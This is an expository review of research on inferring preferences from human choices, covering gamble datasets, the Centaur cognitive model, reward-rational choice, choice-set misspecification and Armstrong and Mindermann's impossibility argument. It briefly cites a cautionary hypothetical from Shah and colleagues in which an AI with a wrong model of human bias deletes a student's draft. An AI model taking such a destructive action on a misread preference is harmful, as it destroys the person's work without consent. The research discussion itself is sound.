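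Even so, the contrast with the earlier Expedia result is a reason not to treat DeepHalo's utilities as stable preferences. DeepHalo beat the logit by 0.098 in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but lost to it by 0.302 in this one. The first test used 91 features and the second only seven, including a hotel's position on the page. If DeepHalo had learned travellers' lasting preferences about hotels, its predictions should have held up better when the menus changed. Context effects are not the only cause, because DeepMNL has none and did worst of all. A utility can stay the same on every menu and still describe only the period the training data came from.

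The circuit's accuracy on later searches does not prove that preferences are stable either. Expedia orders the hotel listings, so a hotel's position partly reflects what the site expects people to book. A model can learn that users tend to book hotels near the top and predict well as long as the site ranks hotels the same way, whatever those users want from a hotel.

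## Networks trained on thousands of choices between gambles

A hotel site's records reflect both what users want and what the site chose to show them. Psychologists who study risk avoid this problem by designing the options themselves. In their standard experiment, a participant chooses between two gambles, each a short list of payoffs and probabilities, and wins real money based on her choices. Until recently, influential papers used a few dozen pairs of gambles, and even the largest dataset had fewer than 300.

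Theories do better than networks on small datasets. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a 2015 competition in which entrants had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from. Models built by psychologists and economists mostly beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models came out ahead. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) later reported choices on more than 10,000 pairs.

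### The choices13k dataset

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) summarises the procedure. Each participant saw 20 pairs of gambles and chose ten times from each pair, in two blocks of five. They earned $0.75 plus a bonus that depended on one randomly selected choice. The researchers excluded anyone who picked the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time, which left 14,711 people.

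The *choices13k* dataset contains 13,006 problems, according to the description published with it. Thomas and colleagues count 14,568, probably because they treat a pair of gambles shown both with and without feedback as two problems. Peterson and colleagues analysed 9,831, leaving out problems with unstated probabilities and problems where participants did not learn the payoffs after choosing.

A model has to predict what share of the choices went to gamble A. Simple division gives an average of about 20 people per problem. No model can predict the observed shares exactly, because they vary by chance. If each person stuck to one gamble and the true share was 50%, the observed share would typically be off by 11 percentage points.

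Every menu in the data has two options, so the data cannot show whether adding a third would make people choose one of the original two more often. We can still use the data to test whether each gamble has a fixed value. Under a logit with fixed values, the log odds of choosing A over B plus the log odds of choosing B over C must equal the log odds of choosing A over C.

### Lifting one constraint at a time

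The simplest theory values a gamble at its expected value, Σ pᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is a payoff and pᵢ its probability. Peterson and colleagues built a series of networks, each of which drops an assumption of simpler theories. The last column gives the share of new problems on which the model favoured the gamble that participants chose most often, if the paper's main text reports that share.

| Rung | What the network may learn | Majority predicted |
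|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ), with any utility curve u | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Σ π(pᵢ) u(xᵢ), with any u and any weighting π of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Value-based | any function of one gamble's payoffs and probabilities | – |
| Context-dependent | any function of both gambles together | 84.8% |

On the first three rungs, a softmax turns the two gambles' values into a choice probability. The context-dependent network outputs the probability directly.

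A made-up pair of gambles shows how the first two rungs differ. Gamble A has a 10% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing, while gamble B pays $8 for certain. Suppose 55% of the choices were for A, and the expected-utility network starts with utilities of 0 for nothing, 6 for $8 and 50 for $100.

| Network | Utility of $100 | Weight on 10% | Value of A | Value of B | Predicted share of A |
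|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, at the start | 50 | 0.100 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 27% |
| Expected utility, adjusted | 62 | 0.100 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 55% |
| Prospect theory | 50 | 0.124 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 55% |

The expected-utility network can correct its prediction by raising the utility of $100. The prospect-theory network can instead keep that utility and treat a 10% chance as if it were 12.4%. This pair alone is not enough to tell whether people value $100 more than the network's initial utility implied or overweight small chances. A second pair with a 50% chance of $100 could help, because that chance is worth 31 with the higher utility and 25 with the original one, provided people treat 50% as 50%. A network therefore needs many pairs to separate the utility curve from the probability-weighting curve.

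Peterson and colleagues trained networks on up to about 9,000 pairs of gambles and measured the mean squared error on the remaining 1,000 or so, averaging over 50 runs. The learned utility curve resembled those economists had proposed. Each extra dollar added less utility, and the curve differed for losses and gains. It predicted choices better than any of the economists' formulas once the network had a quarter of the data. The learned weighting curve overweighted low and medium probabilities, though much less than most earlier applications of prospect theory had found.

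Replacing prospect theory with the value-based network reduced the error more than replacing expected utility with prospect theory did. Giving the network both gambles at once reduced it the most.

A psychological model called BEAST, which combines expected value with four kinds of mental simulation, outperformed every other model on small training sets but fell behind the context-dependent network as the data grew. Similarly, cumulative prospect theory, the popular modern version of prospect theory, did better than the original on small samples and worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that theories of choice may have stayed simple because researchers had too little data to support complex ones.

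### An interpretable model from the best network

The context-dependent network predicts well but does not explain its predictions. To find out which context mattered, Peterson and colleagues went back to prospect theory's formula and let its curves depend on further information. Letting a payoff's utility depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble hardly improved predictions. Letting it depend on the payoffs of both gambles improved them a great deal, and adding the probabilities improved them slightly more.

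They also looked for the problems on which the network did much better than the classic theories. These were mainly pairs in which one gamble was better throughout, and pairs that set a likely loss against high uncertainty. From this they built a "mixture of theories" with two utility curves and two probability weightings. Small networks that take both gambles as input set how much of each to use. When one gamble dominates the other in this way, the model doesn't use these curves and predicts a single learned probability instead. It predicted the majority's choice on 84.2% of problems and needed less data than the unconstrained network.

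The model mixes a loss-averse utility curve with one that treats gains and losses alike, and a weighting that leaves probabilities unchanged with one that overweights small probabilities. Because the mix changes with the payoffs, the model has no single measure of how much participants dislike losses. The data are also averages over people, so a shift in the mix could reflect differences between people rather than one person changing strategy. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the model to individual participants, and its error on their new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

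Some pairs of gambles are easier to compare than others, which could explain the gain from seeing both gambles even if the second doesn't change how much anyone wants the first. When one gamble is better in every respect, most people notice even if the difference in value is small. A softmax of two fixed values cannot represent this.

The approach also works for games, where the outcome depends on another player. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making*, analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. They found that a deep network again predicted decisions better than the leading theories, and they again modified it into a model people can interpret.

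### Laboratory students and online workers

If the network had learned how people in general respond to risk, it should also predict choices from other experiments. Thomas and colleagues tested this with data from the 2015 competition, which cover 446 participants and 150 problems. The participants were students at two Israeli universities. Each made 750 choices in a laboratory, and average earnings were about 45 shekels.

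Thomas and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each dataset. For the laboratory version, they first trained it on choices simulated by BEAST, since 150 problems are too few to train a network. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, on problems kept out of training.

| Network trained on | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
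| Online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Laboratory choices, with noise added | 1.43 | 1.53 |

Each network did well on new problems from its own source and badly on problems from the other. An error of 2.77 means that the predicted share was typically off by 17 percentage points. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the poor results on the other source, because an overfitted network would also have done badly on new problems from its own source.

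The two datasets share few problems, so Thomas and colleagues gave both networks the same pairs of gambles and tested which features predicted the networks' disagreements. The difference in expected value alone explained about 42% of the variation in those disagreements. Whenever one gamble was clearly better, the network trained on the online data predicted choice shares closer to 50% than the other network did.

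The clearest cases involve stochastic dominance. A gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Thomas and colleagues give this example:

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and probabilities | $12 (5%), $14 (5%), $96 (90%) | $12 (10%), $90 (5%), $96 (85%) |
| Chance of $12 or more | 100% | 100% |
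| Chance of $14 or more | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of $90 or more | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of $96 or more | 90% | 85% |

Anyone who prefers more money to less has a reason to pick A, whatever their taste for risk. On nearly all such problems, between 84% and 100% of people in the laboratory chose the dominating gamble. Online, the share was between 62% and 97%.

### Inattention or a taste for risk

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers had the same tastes as the students but chose more erratically. They tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the laboratory network. The resulting model assumed that some participants guess and the rest follow the network's prediction with its log odds multiplied by a factor below 1, which pulls the probability towards 50%. The best fit to the online training data had 27.6% of participants guessing and a factor of 0.62.

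Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose the better gamble. The factor reduces the log odds from 2.94 to 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of 86%. With 27.6% of people guessing, the predicted share choosing the better gamble is 0.724 × 86% + 0.276 × 50% = 76%. These adjustments leave a prediction of 50% unchanged.

With these two numbers, the network's error on new online problems fell from 2.77 to 1.53, close to the 1.30 of the same kind of network trained on thousands of online problems. No other model trained on laboratory data did as well. Adding the noise also made predictions of the laboratory choices worse, as expected if the students chose more carefully than the people online.

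Peterson and colleagues' model learned its fixed probability for dominated gambles from the online data, so the workers' lapses became part of its theory of choice. The noise can also distort the other curves. In the example, a drop from 95% to 76% cuts the log odds by 60%, and a drop from 99% to 82% cuts them by 67%. Because large differences shrink more than small ones, utilities inferred from these shares may understate how much extra money matters to people, and part of the apparent risk preference would then be due to inattention.

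The test doesn't prove that inattention caused the whole gap. The online workers also differed from the students in nationality, pay and practice. The data contain only average shares, so nobody can tell which participants guessed, if any did. The noise model cannot predict a share above 86%, but the workers' actual shares were sometimes higher. The laboratory isn't a perfect standard either. Thomas and colleagues cite one study in which Mechanical Turk workers did better than laboratory participants on a test of attention.

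### Centaur, a model of 160 experiments

Peterson and Griffiths later joined a much larger project. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues gathered 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other subjects. They rewrote each participant's session as text, with the instructions, the options and the choices in order, and called the collection Psych-101. They then created Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the words that recorded people's choices. Fine-tuning kept the original model's parameters fixed and added 0.15% more.

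Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of training and tested the models on those participants' choices. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, while the psychologists' models assigned 57%. Centaur's predictions were better in all but one of the experiments compared.

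The psychologists' models used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur was given each participant's earlier choices and could adjust to that person. This advantage may explain some of Centaur's lead.

Harder tests used experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the negative log-likelihood.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
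| A familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three uncertain rewards, after training on two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur predicted best on all three, but it still predicted poorly on the logic questions. If the experiment kept the standard five answer options, giving each one equal probability would score 1.61.

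In another test, Centaur generated whole sessions from its own previous choices. On a task with two uncertain rewards, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the participants' 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) compare the potential value of a reliable simulated participant to that of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Researchers could try experiments on such a system before recruiting people.

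### What Centaur's critics dispute

Critics doubt that Centaur behaves like a person outside familiar experiments. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report, describes tests by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers concludes that Centaur can't be trusted to generalise beyond its training data. The tests show that it can match human choices without human limits on memory and speed, but they don't contradict its accuracy on Psych-101.

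Even if Centaur passed every such test, another objection would remain, which is that it may predict behaviour without explaining it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes Psych-101 as a resource but argues that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it includes no proposed mental mechanism and the same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, human or not.

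Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on an artificial agent in economic games. It predicted 35% of the agent's responses and 64% of people's, so the trained model is specific to humans. That does not answer the objection, which is about what the method could fit if researchers trained it on the agent's data.

The dispute continued with *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a framework for interpreting the performance of AI systems. It objects to inferring from Centaur's accurate predictions that the model works like the mind.

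Binz and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism in the original paper. They write that researchers still have to turn Centaur into a theory, and they show on a small scale how it can help. Participants in one experiment chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the three rules in the experiment's original study but worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, on a measure where lower is better.

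The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, people had chosen the option that a more reliable expert favored over the one with more positive ratings. A weighted average of the two strategies scored as well as Centaur (71.7), and a reader can understand it. Other researchers have used the same method to find gaps in models of moral choices.

### How much is predictable, and what people would endorse

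Accuracy measures how much of people's behaviour a model can predict from the information it receives. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

If a naive rule has an error of 10, a model has 4 and the best possible prediction has 2, the model's completeness is 75%. Even the best possible prediction has some error because people facing the same gamble may choose differently. That error can fall if researchers record more, such as the gamble's wording or who was choosing. Liang reports that classic economic models are nearly complete for several simple tasks, such as predicting the guaranteed sum that people value as much as a two-outcome lottery.

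The formula's result does not depend on why a choice is predictable. For the online gambles, we can use the laboratory network as the naive rule and the best network that Thomas and colleagues trained on the online choices (error 1.00) as the limit. The two noise parameters then achieve a completeness of 70%, though neither describes anything the participants wanted.

Someone who learns that she picked a dominated gamble would probably call it a mistake. If she turned down a favourable bet because a loss would upset her, she might stand by that choice or decide that she had been too cautious. A network gains accuracy by predicting any of these choices. To distinguish mistakes from choices people stand by, an experimenter could show participants their own choices, explain the alternatives and ask which ones they would change.

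## The two packs of peanuts: inferring utility through a model of the chooser

A shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is flashy and expensive, and the other is dull, cheaper and holds more nuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that watches her and assumes she compared both packs will conclude she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to show how an observer can record a choice correctly and still misread what the person wants.

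The robot would predict the shopper's next purchase well, since she will probably overlook the dull pack again. Its mistake does harm only when it acts for her, for instance if it does her shopping and leaves the pack she would have liked better. To avoid the mistake, the robot needs a correct model of how she chose as well as a record of what she chose.

### Reward-rational choice

People give robots information about what they want in many ways. They demonstrate a task, compare two attempts at it, give instructions or switch the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as noisy choices from a menu. The reward r is a number for each trajectory, meaning each course of action the robot could follow. A grounding function ψ translates every option on the menu into a trajectory. The probability that the person picks option c from menu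 C is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over all options c′ in C.

This is the multinomial logit with β times the reward as the utility. If β is 0, the person picks at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks the best option. When an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| What the person does | Menu | What the options stand for |
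|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | the two trajectories | themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | every trajectory she could have demonstrated | themselves |
| Switches the robot off | switching it off, or doing nothing | the robot stops, or carries on |
| Gives an instruction | every instruction she could have given | any trajectory that fits the instruction |
| Leaves a room in some state | every state the room could be in | the past actions that lead to that state |

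For example, a robot may find a room with a paved path and a spotless carpet. If people didn't mind walking on the carpet, it would probably show some wear, so the robot can infer that it should keep to the path.

The robot sees the whole menu only in a comparison. In the other cases it has to guess what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues point out that guessing lets the robot learn from choices among more trajectories than anyone could list, but that a wrong guess about the menu can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

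The robot learns by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible reward by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose it considers only two explanations of the peanut purchase, gives them equal prior probability, and sets β to 1.

| | She likes packaging | She likes a bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the flashy pack | 2 | 0 |
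| Utility of the dull pack | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of buying the flashy pack if she saw both | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of buying it if she saw only that pack | 100% | 100% |

If the robot assumes the correct one-item menu, the purchase is equally likely under both explanations, so its belief stays at 50/50. If it assumes the wrong two-item menu, its belief that she likes packaging rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or about 88%. More data make the error worse. If she overlooks the dull pack on three trips, the robot's belief rises to 99.8% with the wrong menu and stays at 50% with the correct one.

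The robot can reduce this error by accounting for its uncertainty about whether she noticed the dull pack. If it assumes a 50% chance that she missed it, regardless of her tastes, one purchase raises its belief that she prefers the pack she bought to only 63%.

### When the robot assumes the wrong menu

Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by whether the robot's assumed menu omits options from the person's real menu, adds options to it, or does both. They also sort them by whether the best option across the two menus was available to the person. They leave out cases where the person picks an option outside the assumed menu, because the robot would then detect its error and could fall back on safe behaviour.

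They measured the effect of each error in simulations. The robot had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with some lava squares to reach a goal in the far corner. A simulated person picked the best path on her menu according to the true reward, which depended on lava, reaching the goal and the time taken. The robot then inferred the weights on lava and time. Regret is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong menu, and it is negative when that error happened to help. Each average covers 24 cases, six in each of four grids.

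| Class | Robot's assumed menu | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the real menu | on both menus | 0.04 |
| A2 | the real menu and more | on both menus | −0.04 |
| A3 | overlaps with the real menu | on both menus | −0.001 |
| B2 | the real menu and more | only on the robot's menu | 0.228 |
| B3 | overlaps with the real menu | only on the robot's menu | 2.059 |

The peanuts belong to class B2 if the shopper would have preferred the dull pack, and to A2 if she would have bought the flashy one anyway.

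The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong menu usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. Class B3 had the highest average because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one example, both paths on the person's real menu cross a lot of lava, and she picks the slightly better one. The robot's menu includes that path, but all its other paths are shorter and cross less lava. Her choice is therefore the worst option on the robot's menu, and the robot infers that she likes lava and long paths.

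Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic error in a fifth grid. People tend to think that a path to a goal should end there, so the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. This excluded a path that avoided the lava, so she had to demonstrate a long one that crossed it. The robot assumed that she had considered the lava-free path and rejected it. Including that one extra path in her options led to a regret of 0.666.

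Some errors cancel out on average. If the person would pick the same option from two menus, the robot may assume the second menu when the first is real. Its regret is then the reward it would have earned by assuming the first menu minus the reward it earns by assuming the second. If the menus swap roles, the regret has the same size and the opposite sign. When both cases are equally likely, the average regret is zero, which explains the matching 0.04 and −0.04 for classes A1 and A2.

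Inattention rarely meets these conditions. Shoppers often notice fewer products than the shelf holds and hardly ever more, so the two kinds of error don't balance out. The theorem also doesn't apply if the shopper would have picked the dull pack had she seen it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming large menus, which makes the disasters of class B3 less likely. In the peanut example, however, assuming the larger menu is the robot's mistake. The simulated people also chose perfectly, mostly from randomly generated menus, so the averages don't show how much harm the errors would do with real people.

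### Preferences revealed despite limited attention

Sometimes an observer can learn a preference without knowing which options the person overlooked. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that a person has one fixed ranking and picks the best option in her consideration set. They also assume that removing an option she had not considered leaves her consideration set unchanged. This holds if she doesn't know the option exists, if she looks only at the three cheapest products, or if she looks only at the first page of search results.

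Under this condition, x is revealed to be preferred to y if she picks x from a menu that contains y but picks something else once y is removed. Her choice can change only if her consideration set changed, and that set would have stayed the same if she had not considered y. So she must have considered y when she picked x.

The following choices from three options show what the rule can settle. Two rankings explain them, each with its own pattern of attention.

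| Menu | Choice | If she ranks z, x, y | If she ranks x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | she overlooks z | she considers all three |
| x, y | x | she considers both | she considers both |
| y, z | y | she overlooks z | she considers both |
| x, z | z | she considers both | she overlooks x |

Removing y from the full menu changes her choice from x to z, so she prefers x to y. Both rankings agree on this but disagree about where z belongs. The table already covers every menu of two or three options, so further choices from these menus cannot settle the disagreement.

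These choices violate Sen's condition alpha, so no ranking fits them if she considers every option. Masatlioglu and colleagues can infer a preference only because the choices are inconsistent. If someone's choices fit a single ranking, she could have considered everything or noticed only the options she picked, so they can't infer a preference with their rule. The rule doesn't help with the peanuts either, because the shopper still buys the flashy pack if the shop removes the dull one.

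The rule can even show that someone prefers one product to another when she never buys the first if both are available. In another example by Masatlioglu and colleagues, a supermarket displays products in two aisles, and a customer visits only the first, which has room for two products. Her true ranking, from best to worst, is t, x, z, y. Products x and y come in large boxes that can't share an aisle, and the supermarket always puts y in the first aisle when it is in stock.

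| In stock | First aisle | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

Removing y changes her choice from z to x, so she prefers z to y. Removing z then changes it from x to t, so she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed judging welfare from choices without a model of how people make them. By their criterion, y is better for her than x, because she sometimes picks y when x is in stock but never picks x when y is.

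The rule lets us infer less from the decoy effect. If someone picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, d}, where d is the decoy, we can infer that she prefers y to d, but not whether she prefers y to x. She may prefer y but notice it only when the decoy draws attention to it, or she may prefer x but overlook it when the decoy is present.

The theory is testable. If the rule implies that someone prefers x to y and also y to x, or implies any longer cycle, no single ranking with this kind of attention fits her choices. But the condition on attention can fail without producing a cycle. Removing a product that a shopper had overlooked on a crowded shelf might help her notice a third product she likes better. Her choice would change, and we would wrongly infer from the rule that she had considered and rejected the removed product.

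Some condition on attention is essential. Without one, an observer can always claim that the person overlooked everything except what she picked, so any choices fit any ranking.

### Why behaviour alone does not determine a reward

Inattention is only one way people fail to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider all possible ways of choosing at once. They split a person into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and wants to recover R.

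Suppose that a shopper buys the flashy peanuts every time. At least four combinations of planner and reward fit her behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for buying the flashy pack, 0 for anything else |
| picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for buying the flashy pack, 0 for anything else |
| buys the flashy pack whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
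| picks the best pack she notices, and notices only the flashy one | more for the dull pack than for the flashy one |

Every reward function fits her behaviour, because for any reward we can define a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour. Watching her for longer would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. This problem is more serious than the arbitrary zero and unit of utility, which leave the order of the options intact, because an assistant that guesses the reward may get that order backwards. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the worst loss possible under any reward.

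Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that this does not help to find the right reward:

1. Applying a planner to a reward produces the behaviour, and the instruction to do so is short. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
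2. A few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the first three pairs in the table. The first, for example, needs a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
3. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. A few more lines reverse the sign of a reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Every sensible pair therefore has a twin with the opposite reward and almost the same complexity.

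Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a real person is much more complex than the first three pairs. It would have to include the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate or wine. People in different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and even one person's view can change over time. Armstrong and Mindermann support this argument with such examples, but they present it as a conjecture and do not prove it.

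They acknowledge that the rest of the argument also has a weak point, which is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code. The result covers only languages that can express the steps above briefly. Even in those languages, theories with "almost the same complexity" can differ enough to matter. A common way of favouring simple theories halves a theory's weight for every extra bit of code, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. But an instruction to pick the lowest number is as short as one to pick the highest, so we have no reason to expect the wrong theory to need the extra bits.

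Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if the measure also counts computing time. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of 0 for everything, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the first two pairs.

Evidence other than behaviour can help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely combination could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables stood for, reading the code might show which explanation is right. Reading a human brain raises the same problem of interpretation. We would watch a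 real Alice in other situations, but people who do this already assume a good deal about how others choose.

### Adding assumptions about the chooser

A person's errors can be informative if the observer knows how she errs. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole, with a reward on each side. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour which one she values more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows she is an optimist can therefore learn more from her than from a rational person.

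The same approach fails if the observer assumes the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An AI system that instead assumed he had a strong preference for immediate pleasure might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

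Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned routes, then adjusted the reward until the network reproduced each person's behaviour. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always minimises the opposite reward also plans consistently. So in one version they also gave the network some tasks with known rewards, and in the other they also assumed people are close to optimal.

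They found that learning the bias could lead to better rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned inaccurately, and its errors outweighed the gain from learning the bias, even compared with an exact planner that used a slightly wrong model of rationality. Better networks could reduce these errors, but they would still depend on the assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann respond by stating such assumptions openly. They call them normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. The theorem implies that they must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone.

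*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) suggests what some of these assumptions are. Participants ranked 47 choices between bundles of items by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked item X. Their rankings matched those of a model that, like the robot, applies Bayes' rule to a logit. In a further experiment, participants did not expect others to choose perfectly.

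Two of the 47 choices show how the rejected options affect the inference. In one, a person picks candy X over candies A, B, C and D, each offered alone. In the other, she picks a bundle of X, A, B and C over D alone. Suppose every other candy has a utility of 1, and X is equally likely to have a utility of 3 or 1. The first choice raises the probability that she especially likes X from 50% to 76%. The second raises it only to 51%, since almost anyone would take four candies over one.

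The study is evidence that people share an assumption of approximate rationality, but not that the assumption is correct, since observers could all misjudge the peanut shopper in the same way. The model also treats the options as known, so it doesn't address how people guess what someone else has noticed.

### A bounded reasoner with stable preferences

An observer can also build in a detailed theory of how people make mistakes. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024), do this with a theory by the psychologist Andrew Howes and colleagues. It assumes that people have a stable utility function but can only perceive it imperfectly. For each menu, a person has two kinds of evidence:

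- **A rough estimate of each option's utility**, equal to the true utility plus Gaussian noise.
- **A comparison of each pair of options on each attribute**, such as price. She registers one as higher, lower or about equal, and with some probability her answer is random.

She combines this evidence by Bayes' rule into an expected utility for each option, and picks the option with the highest.

The theory predicts decoy effects without assuming any change in preferences. Suppose someone can't tell whether she would enjoy a trip to Paris or London more, and both include free coffee. A third option is the same London trip without the coffee. She can see that London with coffee is at least as good as London without it on every attribute, while Paris may be better on some and worse on others. The comparison is therefore some evidence that London with coffee is a good option, and since she is uncertain,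 she is right to take it into account.

Inferring utilities from choices is hard because the observer sees neither kind of evidence and has to average over everything the person might have perceived. De Peuter and colleagues' Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS) replaces this calculation with two neural networks trained on simulated choices. The first estimates the expected utilities from the evidence, and the second predicts the choice probabilities from the options, the person's utility weights and the amounts of noise. In a test on gambles, the first network's expected utilities ranked the options in the same order as the original calculation in 92% of cases.

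The method looks for the weights and noise levels that make a set of real choices most probable. A variant, LC-CRCS, also lets the menu's average features change the weights, as in the linear context logit.

De Peuter and colleagues tested both versions on four sets of human choices. In the hotel study, participants chose from menus of three hotels that differed in price and rating, and the menus were designed to produce context effects. In the property study, each participant ranked three properties by value hundreds of times, and the top-ranked one counted as the choice. Other participants chose among six imaginary cars or judged which of two voting districts was more compact. The first four rows of the table give the total negative log-likelihood on held-out choices.

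| | Logit | Linear context logit | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |
| Agreement with separate rankings of districts | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.622 | 0.525 |

LC-CRCS predicted better than the linear context logit on every dataset except the car data, but only by 1% to 3%. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that the car data contained too few different menus to train the networks well. CRCS had a larger advantage when data were scarce. In a test that used each person's recorded answers to at most 25 questions about properties, both versions predicted the remaining answers better than their rivals.

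The last row comes from a direct test of the inferred utilities. Small groups of people had ranked six sets of districts by compactness, separately from the pairwise judgements. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to the pairwise judgements and ranked the same six sets by the resulting utilities. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, a value of 0.622 means the two rankings agree on the order of 81% of pairs, and 0.286 means they agree on 64%.

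The linear context logit predicted the pairwise judgements better than CRCS, but its utilities agreed much less with the rankings, even though the judgements and rankings concerned the same question about the same kind of object. This may be because the logit's context terms absorbed part of what belonged in its basic weights.

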